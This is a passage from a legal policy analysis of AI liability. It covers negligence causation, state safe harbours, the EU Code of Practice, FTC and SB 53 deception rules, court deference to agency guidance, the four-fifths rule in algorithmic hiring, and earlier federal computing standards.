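Causation is probably the hardest problem. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that it will decide negligence claims and that they will depend heavily on the facts of each case. *The T.J. Hooper* had unusually good evidence of causation. Four other tows had taken shelter after a milder forecast, and the captain of one of the two tugs in the case testified that he would have done the same if he had heard the later forecast. An expert in a chatbot case could run the same conversation through a model with stronger safeguards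 and see how its answers change, but that test could not show whether the different answers would have prevented the death.

The difficulty is greater for guidance about a company's internal procedures. Suppose a developer never wrote the risk assessment that a framework recommends, and its model later gives a user dangerous medical advice. The user has to show that the assessment would probably have revealed the problem, that the developer would then have fixed it, and that the fix would have prevented the injury. If the framework had recommended a specific test for dangerous medical advice, an expert could run that test on the model to see whether it would have caught the problem.

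## What does a company gain by following a framework, and risk by promising to?

A company that follows a recognised framework usually gains some evidence that it took reasonable care, which a jury can accept or reject. A few state laws go further and excuse the company from certain claims, but hardly anyone appears to have used them in court. The risk of promising to follow a framework is better established. If the promise is false, the FTC or a state attorney general can treat it as deceiving consumers.

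### Safe harbours in Ohio, Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a firm from some liability if it followed a named standard. Ohio passed one in 2018 for companies that suffer data breaches. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, the company needs a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework. The list includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the ISO 27000 family of international standards, and NIST Special Publication 800-171, the catalogue that the Pentagon wrote into its contracts. After a framework is revised, the company has a year to conform to the new version. A small firm can have a simpler programme than a bank, because the requirements depend on the company's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data.

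The company must also comply with its own programme. It then has an affirmative defence, which frees a defendant who proves it from liability, according to an analysis by the Ohio Legislature. The defence covers tort claims, such as negligence, that allege poor security caused a data breach, but not claims for breach of contract.

Texas adapted the idea to AI. Its law, the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a short list of mostly intentional acts, such as building a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. A defendant is not liable if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One is an internal review, which counts only if the company "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the NIST AI RMF, or with another recognised framework.

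The Colorado General Assembly (2024) passed a more demanding version, but it never took effect. Under that Act, a company would have had to discover and fix the violation, and otherwise comply with both the NIST AI RMF and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or with an approved alternative. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the Act was due to start on 30 June, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

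The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), now the current text, contains no framework defence. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, a date that had not changed when Zweifel-Keegan discussed it in *A view from DC* (2026) on 20 November.

| Law | Framework that counts | Who must prove compliance | Claims covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Listed cybersecurity frameworks | The company | Tort claims over data breaches |
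| Texas, in force since January 2026 | NIST Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI framework | Not stated, but probably the company | The attorney general's actions under the AI law |
| Colorado's 2024 Act, never in force | NIST AI RMF and ISO 42001, or an approved alternative | The company | The attorney general's actions under the Act |
| Colorado's 2026 Act, from January 2027 | None | Does not apply | None |

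Colorado probably dropped the defence because it also dropped the duties the defence applied to. The 2024 Act would have required companies to assess risks and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The new Act mostly requires them to tell people about automated decisions, keep records and offer a human review. A company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly.

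Colorado's attorney general has also said informally that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind the office later.

California considered a wider safe harbour, which would have protected developers from claims by injured people as well as by the state. The 2025 version of the bill, SB 813, gave certified developers an affirmative defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, unless they had intentionally done wrong, according to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026. Senator McNerney's office says the law sets up a voluntary system in which independent organisations assess AI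 models from January 2027. A good assessment should at least be useful evidence of care in a negligence case.

### A hiring tool in Texas

A recruitment firm in Houston sells a tool that uses a language model to rank job applicants. One of its managers secretly instructs the model to mark down members of a particular religion. The firm has probably broken the Texas law, since companies are generally responsible for what their managers do at work. In March an internal review finds the instruction, and the firm deletes it.

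In May a rejected applicant complains through the attorney general's website. The attorney general can demand information about the tool, its training data and the firm's safeguards, and must send a written notice before suing. The firm then has 60 days to cure the violation, document how it did so and change its policies to prevent a repeat. If it does, the attorney general cannot sue, whether or not the firm followed a framework.

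But the applicants have already lost the jobs, so the attorney general may argue that the firm can't cure the violation. An uncurable violation costs $80,000 to $200,000, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable one. If a court counted ten rejected applicants as ten uncurable violations, the firm would owe between $800,000 and $2 million.

The defence now becomes valuable. The firm shows that its own review found the instruction and produces records to prove that it substantially complies with the NIST profile. The profile lists more than 200 suggested actions, and the statute does not specify how many are enough.

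The firm could have claimed the defence more easily if it had found the instruction by testing the model. The condition about NIST applies only to internal reviews, so a company that discovers a violation through testing or an outside complaint has the defence without following any framework. Read literally, the Texas text doesn't require the company to fix what it found, although a court might well expect it to. The law therefore gives companies a reason to look for problems, but only a weak reason to adopt the NIST profile.

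The rejected applicants can't sue under the Texas AI law, but they can still sue under federal employment discrimination law, where the Texas defence would not help the firm.

### Has any defendant won with one of these defences?

Ohio's law has been in force for eight years, but no reported decision appears to have cleared a company under it. There appear to be no rulings on the Texas defence either, and nobody could use Colorado's.

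That is less surprising than it sounds. Most data-breach suits settle, or end early because the plaintiffs can't show harm. An affirmative defence usually needs evidence, so it helps little early on, when a company most wants to end the case. Pleading it also invites the plaintiffs' lawyers to look for gaps in the company's security programme, which the company may be reluctant to defend just after a large breach.

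The Ohio law could still have had some effect out of court, for example by lowering settlements or persuading small firms to write a security programme. No good measurement of either seems to exist.

### Maine's experiment with doctors

Maine's legislature tried a similar idea in 1990, as Smith (2011) describes in *Maine's Medical Liability Demonstration Project*. It wanted to see whether doctors would practise less "defensive medicine", such as ordering tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, if following guidelines protected them legally. National specialty organisations and the doctors' own peers supplied the guidelines. The project produced 19 between 1990 and 1992, covering anaesthesia, emergency medicine, obstetrics and radiology. Participating doctors could plead compliance as an affirmative defence in a malpractice suit, but patients could not use the guidelines against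 a doctor who had departed from them.

More than 400 doctors joined. In an early report, *Maine shields physicians from malpractice charges*, enrolment ranged from 90% of anaesthesiologists to over 97% of eligible radiologists. They had little reason to refuse, because joining gave them a possible defence and exposed them to no new claims. High enrolment is therefore poor evidence that the doctors changed how they treated patients.

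Maine extended the project to eight years, then let it expire by 2000. Its supporters had concluded that no doctor had used the defence in any court case.

Nobody managed to measure the guidelines' effect on medical practice. *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995) reports that GAO lacked the data to tell whether defensive medicine had declined. The state's major insurer kept its claims in six incompatible systems, and doctors recorded diagnoses and procedures inconsistently. The guidelines may also have discouraged some patients' lawyers from suing, which court records would not show.

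Maine's doctors could ignore the guidelines and be no worse off than before. By contrast, the switch to national standards that Frakes studied changed the rule for every doctor in a state, whether or not they signed up. That may partly explain why he found an effect on treatment. AI safe harbours mostly resemble Maine's and are likely to matter most to companies that face a serious risk of being sued and can meet the standard cheaply.

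### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has attached a voluntary code to a binding law with large fines. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document their models and respect copyright, among other things. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act states these duties broadly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more specific ways to meet them.

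A company that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, which should make its demands more predictable and reduce paperwork. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

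Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral among the first 26 signatories. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation.

The Commission can still find that a company that signed the Code broke the law, because under the Act only a formal European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. The Code is a stopgap until such a standard exists. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

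This is a stronger incentive than Texas or Ohio offers. A developer in Europe has to satisfy the regulator anyway, and following the Code saves it from inventing its own method. In Ohio, a company benefits only if hackers steal data, somebody sues in tort and the case gets far enough for a judge to consider the defence.

### When a promise becomes a deceptive statement

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC has to show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

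The FTC developed this approach with privacy policies. In the 1990s most American websites had no legal duty to publish one, but the FTC treated a published policy as a set of factual claims. GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, settled the first internet privacy case in 1998, after the FTC accused it of misrepresenting what it did with members' information. In 2002 Microsoft settled charges that it exaggerated the security of its Passport login service, although the FTC did not allege that anyone had broken in.

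An even closer precedent for AI frameworks is an arrangement from 2000 that let American companies receive personal data from Europe if they certified that they followed a set of privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC brought dozens of cases under this arrangement and its successor, Privacy Shield, many against companies that still advertised a certification they had let lapse. A company that falsely advertises compliance with the NIST AI RMF would take much the same risk, although the FTC couldn't prove the claim false by pointing to a missing certificate, because NIST doesn't issue one.

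The penalty for a first offence is often mild. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of recovering consumers' money in court. The FTC typically obtains an order lasting up to 20 years, and breaking that order can cost the company over $50,000 per violation. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated the order.

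Recent AI cases follow the same pattern:

- **accessiBe** agreed in 2025 to pay $1 million. The FTC alleged that it had falsely claimed its AI tool could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a voluntary standard for serving people with disabilities.
- **Workado** advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that it was right only 53% of the time on general text, and in 2025 the company accepted an order to stop making unsupported claims.
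- **Pieces Technologies** told hospitals that its system for summarising patient records made severe errors less than once in 100,000 times. It settled with the Texas attorney general in 2024 under the state's own deception law, without paying a penalty.

These claims were about what a product could do, so an investigator could test them. A developer's promise about its future conduct is harder to police, because a broken promise wasn't necessarily false when the company made it. The government has to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or kept repeating it after it had stopped complying. General statements such as "we take safety seriously" are usually too vague to count. Materiality may also be a problem, because someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework may not care whether a board committee receives an auditor's report, though a hospital or a bank probably would.

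Eight states' pending suit over OpenAI's safety claims and California's pending suit against the company should clarify how far deception law reaches. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California also argues that the company is a public nuisance. That theory does not depend on anything OpenAI promised, so California could win without settling how far a company can be held to a safety promise. Promises under the 2026 Accord could lead to similar suits.

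### California's SB 53

Deception law applies mainly to statements a company makes voluntarily, but the California Legislature's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to make certain public disclosures. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain how the company uses national and international standards, and the company must then follow the framework. If a developer writes in its framework that it will carry out a particular NIST practice, it becomes legally required to do so.

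The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether the company is following its framework, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. This avoids some of the difficulties with Section 5, because the attorney general doesn't have to show that consumers cared about the statement. While the bill was in progress, legislators exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

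A company at the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day. The maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, is less than a day's revenue for that company and far less for the leading developers. If delaying a model to finish the promised tests would cost more than the fine, the fine alone won't persuade a developer to wait. Bad publicity might, and so might the use of a violation as evidence in other lawsuits.

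An early dispute also showed how much a framework's wording matters. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 so far.

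AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting with those passed in New York and Illinois. New York allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Will companies simply promise less?

A company can avoid a charge of deception by keeping its promises or by promising less. Promising less is usually cheaper, and the risk of negligence suits also encourages it. Privacy policies are a discouraging example, since many companies learned to write long ones that reserve the right to do almost anything with people's data.

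It is hard to tell how much the fear of lawsuits has led AI companies to promise less, because they have other reasons to do so. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its safety policy by dropping a commitment to hold back training unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. The company blamed competition, saying it made little sense to bind itself while rivals pressed ahead.

SB 53 partly deals with the objection, because it requires large developers to publish a framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can still legally lower its own standard, since the law sets no minimum for how much risk a framework must remove, but customers, insurers and legislators can see the change.

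The EU Code handles this problem better in one respect, because signatories accept a text that others drafted. A company that refuses to sign still has its duties under the Act. American purchasers can do something similar by writing a specific test into the contract, so that a developer can promise less only by giving up the sale.

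## What weight do courts give to agency guidance?

Courts can take agency guidance into account and may adopt its reasoning if they find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. Agencies can also lose cases over their own guidance if staff enforce it as if it were law or if the agency abandons a policy without good reasons.

How a court treats guidance depends on what someone is trying to prove with it:

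- **What a statute means.** The agency's reading is an argument, and the judge decides.
- **A fact, or what good practice is.** Guidance and government test results are evidence, much as they are when a jury decides whether a company took reasonable care.
- **What the agency committed itself to.** Guidance can restrict the agency that issued it, though usually not by much.

### Guidance as an interpretation of a statute

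The basic rule comes from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). Seven workers at a Texas meatpacking plant wanted overtime pay for the several nights a week they waited on the premises in case of fire. The official who administered the wage law had published a bulletin on when waiting counts as work. The Supreme Court held that the bulletin did not bind judges, but they could draw on the official's experience. The bulletin's weight depended on how thoroughly the official had considered the question, how sound the reasoning was, and whether it matched the agency's earlier and later positions.

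From 1984, the *Chevron* doctrine also required judges to accept many reasonable agency readings of ambiguous statutes. The Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves. The decision affected regulations more than guidance, because courts had usually given guidance only *Skidmore* deference, which *Loper Bright* left in place.

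A different test applies when an agency interprets its own regulation. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court allowed judges to defer only if the regulation is still ambiguous after they have tried every ordinary method of interpretation. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, official and considered, and draw on its expertise. If GSA turned its AI clause into a regulation and later explained "reasonable efforts" in an FAQ, a contractor could argue that an answer drafted quickly by one office does not meet the *Kisor* test.

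Guidance is also easy to reverse. The Labor Department advised in 2006 that mortgage loan officers were not entitled to overtime, and in 2010 that they were, without asking for public comment either time. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the department did not need to ask for comment, because interpretive guidance lacks the force of law.

The NIST AI RMF hardly fits this line of cases, because it doesn't interpret a statute that anyone could violate. A court is much more likely to encounter it as evidence.

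### When staff treat guidance as binding

An agency can call a document voluntary and still enforce it. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), power companies challenged Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guidance on how often factories and power plants should monitor their emissions. State officials issued permits to these facilities, and the EPA expected them to apply the guidance. The EPA pointed to a closing paragraph stating that the document was only guidance and created no rights. The D.C. Circuit called that paragraph "boilerplate" and set the guidance aside because the agency was using it to impose new requirements without following the procedure for making a regulation.

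In *Texas v. EEOC* (2019), the Fifth Circuit went further and barred the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, from treating its 2012 guidance on rejecting applicants with criminal records as binding. Texas barred people with felony convictions from some state jobs and feared that it would have to change its rules. The court found that Texas could challenge the guidance because it bound the EEOC's own staff and told employers how to avoid liability. The court ruled against the EEOC because Congress had never let the agency make binding rules under Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute. The EEOC voted to rescind the guidance in October 2026 (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

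A court can also reject guidance for misreading the law. In May 2025 a federal court in Texas struck out parts of the EEOC's harassment guidance (Ogletree Deakins). Mondaq's *EEOC Rescinds Enforcement Guidance on Harassment* explains that the judge considered the sections on sexual orientation and gender identity contrary to Title VII. The rest stayed in place until the EEOC rescinded the whole document in 2026.

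A developer would struggle to bring a similar case against the NIST AI RMF, since NIST has no inspectors who could treat it as mandatory. A regulator that called the framework voluntary but refused permits to every company that hadn't adopted it would be easier to challenge. Agencies have more freedom when they award contracts and grants, because the main rulemaking statute exempts rules on both from its public comment requirement. However, another statute requires comment on many purchasing rules.

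### What the "no enforceable rights" disclaimer does

The disclaimers in OMB's AI memoranda and in executive orders usually stop outsiders from suing over a breach of the documents themselves. But *Appalachian Power* shows that such wording doesn't settle whether guidance is binding in practice.

Cases are harder when an agency departs from its own policy. Agencies generally have to follow their own regulations, but courts are less consistent about internal manuals. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Bureau of Indian Affairs had refused assistance to a couple who lived 15 miles outside their reservation, relying on a residency limit it had never published. The Supreme Court ruled for the couple, partly because the bureau's own manual required it to publish such rules. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security employee wrongly told a woman she was ineligible for benefits and didn't advise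 her to apply in writing, as the agency's manual instructed. She lost because the Court held that the manual had no legal force.

OMB's M-25-21, which requires safeguards for high-impact AI, probably resembles the Social Security manual more closely. It tells officials how to manage their systems, and the disclaimer makes it hard to argue that OMB meant to protect particular people.

An agency that changes a policy still has to explain why if courts can review the change. For example, a 2012 memorandum set up a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. The memorandum stated that it "confers no substantive right". In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court nevertheless stopped the government from ending the programme, because officials had not properly considered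 people's reliance on it. The Court reasoned that the disclaimer could weaken the case for relying on the programme, but that the department had to weigh that reliance first.

The duty to explain has limits. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), e-cigarette companies complained that the Food and Drug Administration had misled them about the evidence they needed for approval. The Supreme Court compared the agency's decisions with its earlier guidance and found that the agency had not unlawfully changed its position on the scientific evidence.

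A memorandum that creates no rights can still help someone indirectly. If the impact assessment it required for the disability benefits model described earlier showed that the model often flagged eligible people, a recipient could use the assessment as evidence when appealing a suspension.

### The Uniform Guidelines, from great deference to a rule of thumb

The longest-running example of agency guidance affecting automated decisions began with paper employment tests. Duke Power, a North Carolina company, required a high school diploma or passing scores on general intelligence tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more black than white workers, and the company couldn't show that they predicted job performance. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII can prohibit such requirements even if the employer did not intend to discriminate,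 a rule known as disparate-impact liability. The Court gave "great deference" to the EEOC's guidelines, which required tests to be related to the job.

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the guidelines affected the result more directly. A paper mill had hired a psychologist shortly before trial to show that its tests predicted job performance. The Court found the study defective under the EEOC's technical standards. Among other flaws, supervisors had ranked workers by vague criteria, and the study had mostly covered experienced white workers, although the mill was testing new applicants, many of them black. A year later, in a case about pregnancy benefits, the Court gave another EEOC guideline little weight because the agency had changed its position and had no power to make binding rules under Title VII.

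Four federal agencies, including the EEOC and the Justice Department, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under their best-known provision, the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

Suppose an employer uses a model to choose applicants for interview:

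| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Women | 300 | 105 | 35% |

The ratio is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70, so the model fails the rule. With the men's rate unchanged, it would have to select at least 120 women, or 40%, to pass.

The number of applicants matters too. If an employer selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is only 0.60, but chance could easily produce that gap. With 10,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 42% give a ratio of 0.84, which passes the rule even though the difference is almost certainly not due to chance. The Guidelines allow for both situations, so the 80% figure was never a complete test.

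An employer that finds an adverse impact can change the procedure or validate it by producing evidence that it is related to the job. Validation can be expensive. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that strongly criticises the Guidelines, counts 34 essential items of documentation for a study showing that scores predict job performance, 25 for one showing that the test measures an important characteristic, and 19 for one showing that the test's content represents the job.

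Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991 but did not include the four-fifths rule. A plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

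Courts now give the four-fifths rule far less deference than agency guidance received in *Griggs*. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), about 1.3% of the black police officers in the data tested positive on a hair drug test, compared with 0.3% of the white officers. Because nearly everyone passed, the ratio of pass rates was about 0.99. The First Circuit still found a disparate impact because the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. So an employer can pass the four-fifths rule and still have to justify its test in court.

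### How hiring vendors designed around the 80% threshold

In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020), Manish Raghavan, Solon Barocas, Jon Kleinberg and Karen Levy examined 18 vendors of algorithmic assessments for job applicants. The products included questionnaires, games and recorded video interviews. Vendors typically trained a model to predict which applicants would resemble an employer's successful workers, or sold a ready-made one.

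The researchers found that some vendors had built the four-fifths rule into their development process. A vendor trains a model, checks its selection rates, removes inputs that contribute to a gap and retrains it until the ratio passes. In the example above, the vendor might find that speaking speed lowers many women's scores and remove that input. If the new model selects 190 of the 400 men and 117 of the 300 women, the rates are 47.5% and 39%, and the ratio is 0.82, which passes. The model applies the same formula to everyone, which matters because Title VII bans adjusting test scores by race or sex.

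The evidence behind the different claims varied in strength:

| Claim | What it rested on |
|---|---|
| Vendors tested their models for bias | Their own websites, white papers and webinars |
| Vendors removed inputs and retrained their models | Vendors' descriptions, including technical material that HireVue and pymetrics had made public |
| The assessments predicted job performance | Mostly the vendors' word, since few published a validation study |
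| Passing the 80% threshold might not be enough legally | The researchers' reading of the statute, the Guidelines and court cases |

Raghavan and colleagues did not test the products, so a vendor could have described a process it didn't follow. A later audit partly filled this gap. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Christo Wilson of Northeastern University and colleagues inspected pymetrics' code and found that it did check models against the four-fifths rule. Pymetrics paid for the audit, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

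This is unusually good evidence that nonbinding guidance influenced how some developers built their models. Engineers can design for a number they can compute much more easily than for a principle such as fairness. But the guidance also led vendors to concentrate on the part they could easily compute. A model with a ratio of 0.82 may be useless at predicting performance, or work worse for one group than another. It may also fail the rule at an employer whose applicants differ from the people in the vendor's test data.

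### The federal government turns against the Guidelines

In May 2023 the EEOC published a document explaining that Title VII and the four-fifths rule applied to AI hiring tools, and that an employer could be liable for a tool it bought from a vendor. The agency removed the document from its website in January 2025. That April, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability (Executive Order 14281). The EEOC then told staff to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact by the end of September. The FTC later made a similar change, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

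On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the Uniform Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional. Its main argument is that employers who fear liability for statistical gaps will make decisions based on race to avoid those gaps. The opinion treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. On that view, a vendor that retrains a model to meet the 80% threshold for each racial group could be breaking the law by doing what the Guidelines encouraged. Raghavan and colleagues discussed that risk in 2020.

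The opinion would also make the employer's defence much easier, because it presumes that job requirements are job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that employers should be able to show that a screening tool measures what the job requires. Burrows also argues that civil rights law is one of the few existing ways to hold anyone accountable when automated hiring systems violate workers' rights.

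The opinion did not repeal the Guidelines, which it describes as still in effect. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out that it also doesn't amend Title VII or bind courts, and private plaintiffs can still sue (Zheliabovskii, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*). The office quotes *Loper Bright* to argue against the EEOC that an agency's reading of a statute must be the best one. But *Loper Bright* also lets judges reject the office's own reading. Under *Skidmore*, that reading's conflict with almost 50 years of federal policy should count against it, although judges may still find the office's constitutional argument persuasive.

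In July 2026 the Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to take final action on its rescission in November, with an effective date in January 2027, and the rescission would not automatically end other agencies' use of the Guidelines. By October the EEOC had sent its proposal to the White House for review (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). As of early December, the EEOC does not appear to have completed the rescission.

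Employers lose more when the EEOC withdraws guidance that gives them a statutory defence. Title VII protects employers who relied in good faith on certain written EEOC interpretations. These included the agency's 1979 affirmative action guidelines, which it rescinded effective 6 July 2026. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warned employers that they could no longer base the defence on these guidelines, although the statute still protects actions they took in good-faith reliance on them before the rescission.

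### Mobley v. Workday

Private lawsuits are now the main test of disparate-impact law for AI hiring tools. In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells software to employers. He alleges that its screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). He received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its tools discriminate.

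The EEOC, then under its previous leadership, filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024. It argued that the law could cover Workday as an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of the employers. Judge Rita Lin accepted the agent theory, rejected the employment agency theory and did not need to decide the indirect employer theory. She considered each argument separately, and the EEOC's support did not decide the outcome, which is fairly typical of how courts treat an agency's views.

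In May 2025 Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported that the court refused in June 2026 to dismiss claims against the company. *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* (Law360) reported that the judge found it "odd" for a California company to argue that California's civil rights laws did not apply. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

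Ending the Uniform Guidelines would have little direct effect on the collective action, because the guidelines never covered age. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion also expressly excludes age discrimination law. The race claim is at greater risk if judges accept the opinion's narrow view of Title VII. In either case, Mobley can proceed without a federal agency's permission, but he has to prove that a particular Workday feature caused the disparity.

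### Face recognition and NIST's tests

Courts sometimes cite AI guidance without relying on it. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit refused copyright for an image whose only listed author was a machine. It cited Copyright Office guidance to show that people who use AI can still register their work, but decided the case on the wording of the copyright statute.

NIST's face recognition tests have had slightly more influence. Developers voluntarily submit algorithms, and NIST publishes their error rates. In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), police were investigating the armed robbery of a shop. A New York police detective ran a still from surveillance video through face recognition software, which returned Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked his photograph from a set of six.

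The defendant's lawyers requested 13 items about the face recognition search, including the algorithm's results in NIST's tests, the source code and error rates. They also cited NIST data to show that face recognition can work very badly on low-resolution images. The prosecution had supplied two items, and the appeals court ordered it to produce the other 11.

The NIST citation probably made little difference to that result. The judges relied on Arteaga's right to a fair trial, his expert's explanation and the fact that no New Jersey court had found the technology reliable. They mentioned NIST when they listed his requests and summarised his arguments, but not as a reason for their decision.

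In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), a murder case, the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the earlier ruling. Police had searched for matches to a photograph from an Instagram account, and one search ranked Miles eighth of ten. The trial judge ordered the prosecution to produce the same 13 items. The Supreme Court declined to treat the list as a fixed checklist, and it reversed the order on source code for now because Miles had not yet shown a particular need for it. But it included the NIST results among the items the prosecution should hand over.

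NIST's tests were therefore part of the court's order, though not the reason for it. The test results have a practical advantage over source code because NIST publishes them, so a developer can hardly object that they are trade secrets. But they may be little help in judging a particular arrest. Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed a brief in *Miles*, explained that investigators often relax or remove the settings that support accuracy, for example by lowering the score a photograph needs to appear on the list. An algorithm that does well in NIST's tests can still put the wrong person on that list.

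## What happened when federal buyers imposed earlier computing standards?

In six attempts to impose a computing standard through purchasing or policy, suppliers usually built what federal buyers demanded, at least in minimal form, but agencies used it much less reliably. Half of the mandates ended within about ten years. The six covered security ratings for operating systems, a family of network protocols, a programming language, accessibility for people with disabilities, a new addressing system for the internet, and secure software development.

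In each case, it matters whether customers used a feature or only bought a product that had it, because a computer can pass a government test for a feature its owner never turns on.

### The Orange Book and "C2 by '92"

By the late 1960s the US military wanted people with different security clearances to share large computers. No commercial system could reliably keep classified files from users without clearance, and the military spent much of the next decade funding attempts to build one that could. According to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), the Defense Department decided in the late 1970s to publish security criteria and evaluate products that companies already sold instead. Lipner is well informed but not detached, because he reviewed the criteria before publication and later ran Microsoft's programme for secure software development.

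A new centre at the National Security Agency published the criteria in August 1983, and people called them the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. The ratings ran from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Two of them matter most here:

- **C2** requires users to log in individually and lets a file's owner decide who else may read it. The system must keep a log of security events and clear old data from storage before reusing it.
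- **B1** adds labels such as "Secret". The system stops a user from copying a Secret file to a place where an uncleared colleague could read it, even if the file's owner would like to share it.

Government staff and contractors evaluated each product, and companies soon found that these evaluators read the criteria differently than they did. IBM expected a C2 rating for its RACF security software, which an early draft of the criteria had named as an example of C2. RACF got C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not clear old data, a step that IBM's engineers thought would slow the computer too much. Evaluators also demanded design documents that the criteria did not clearly require at the lower ratings. Companies hired people to write these documents, and Lipner reports that they went to the evaluators and did not guide the engineers.

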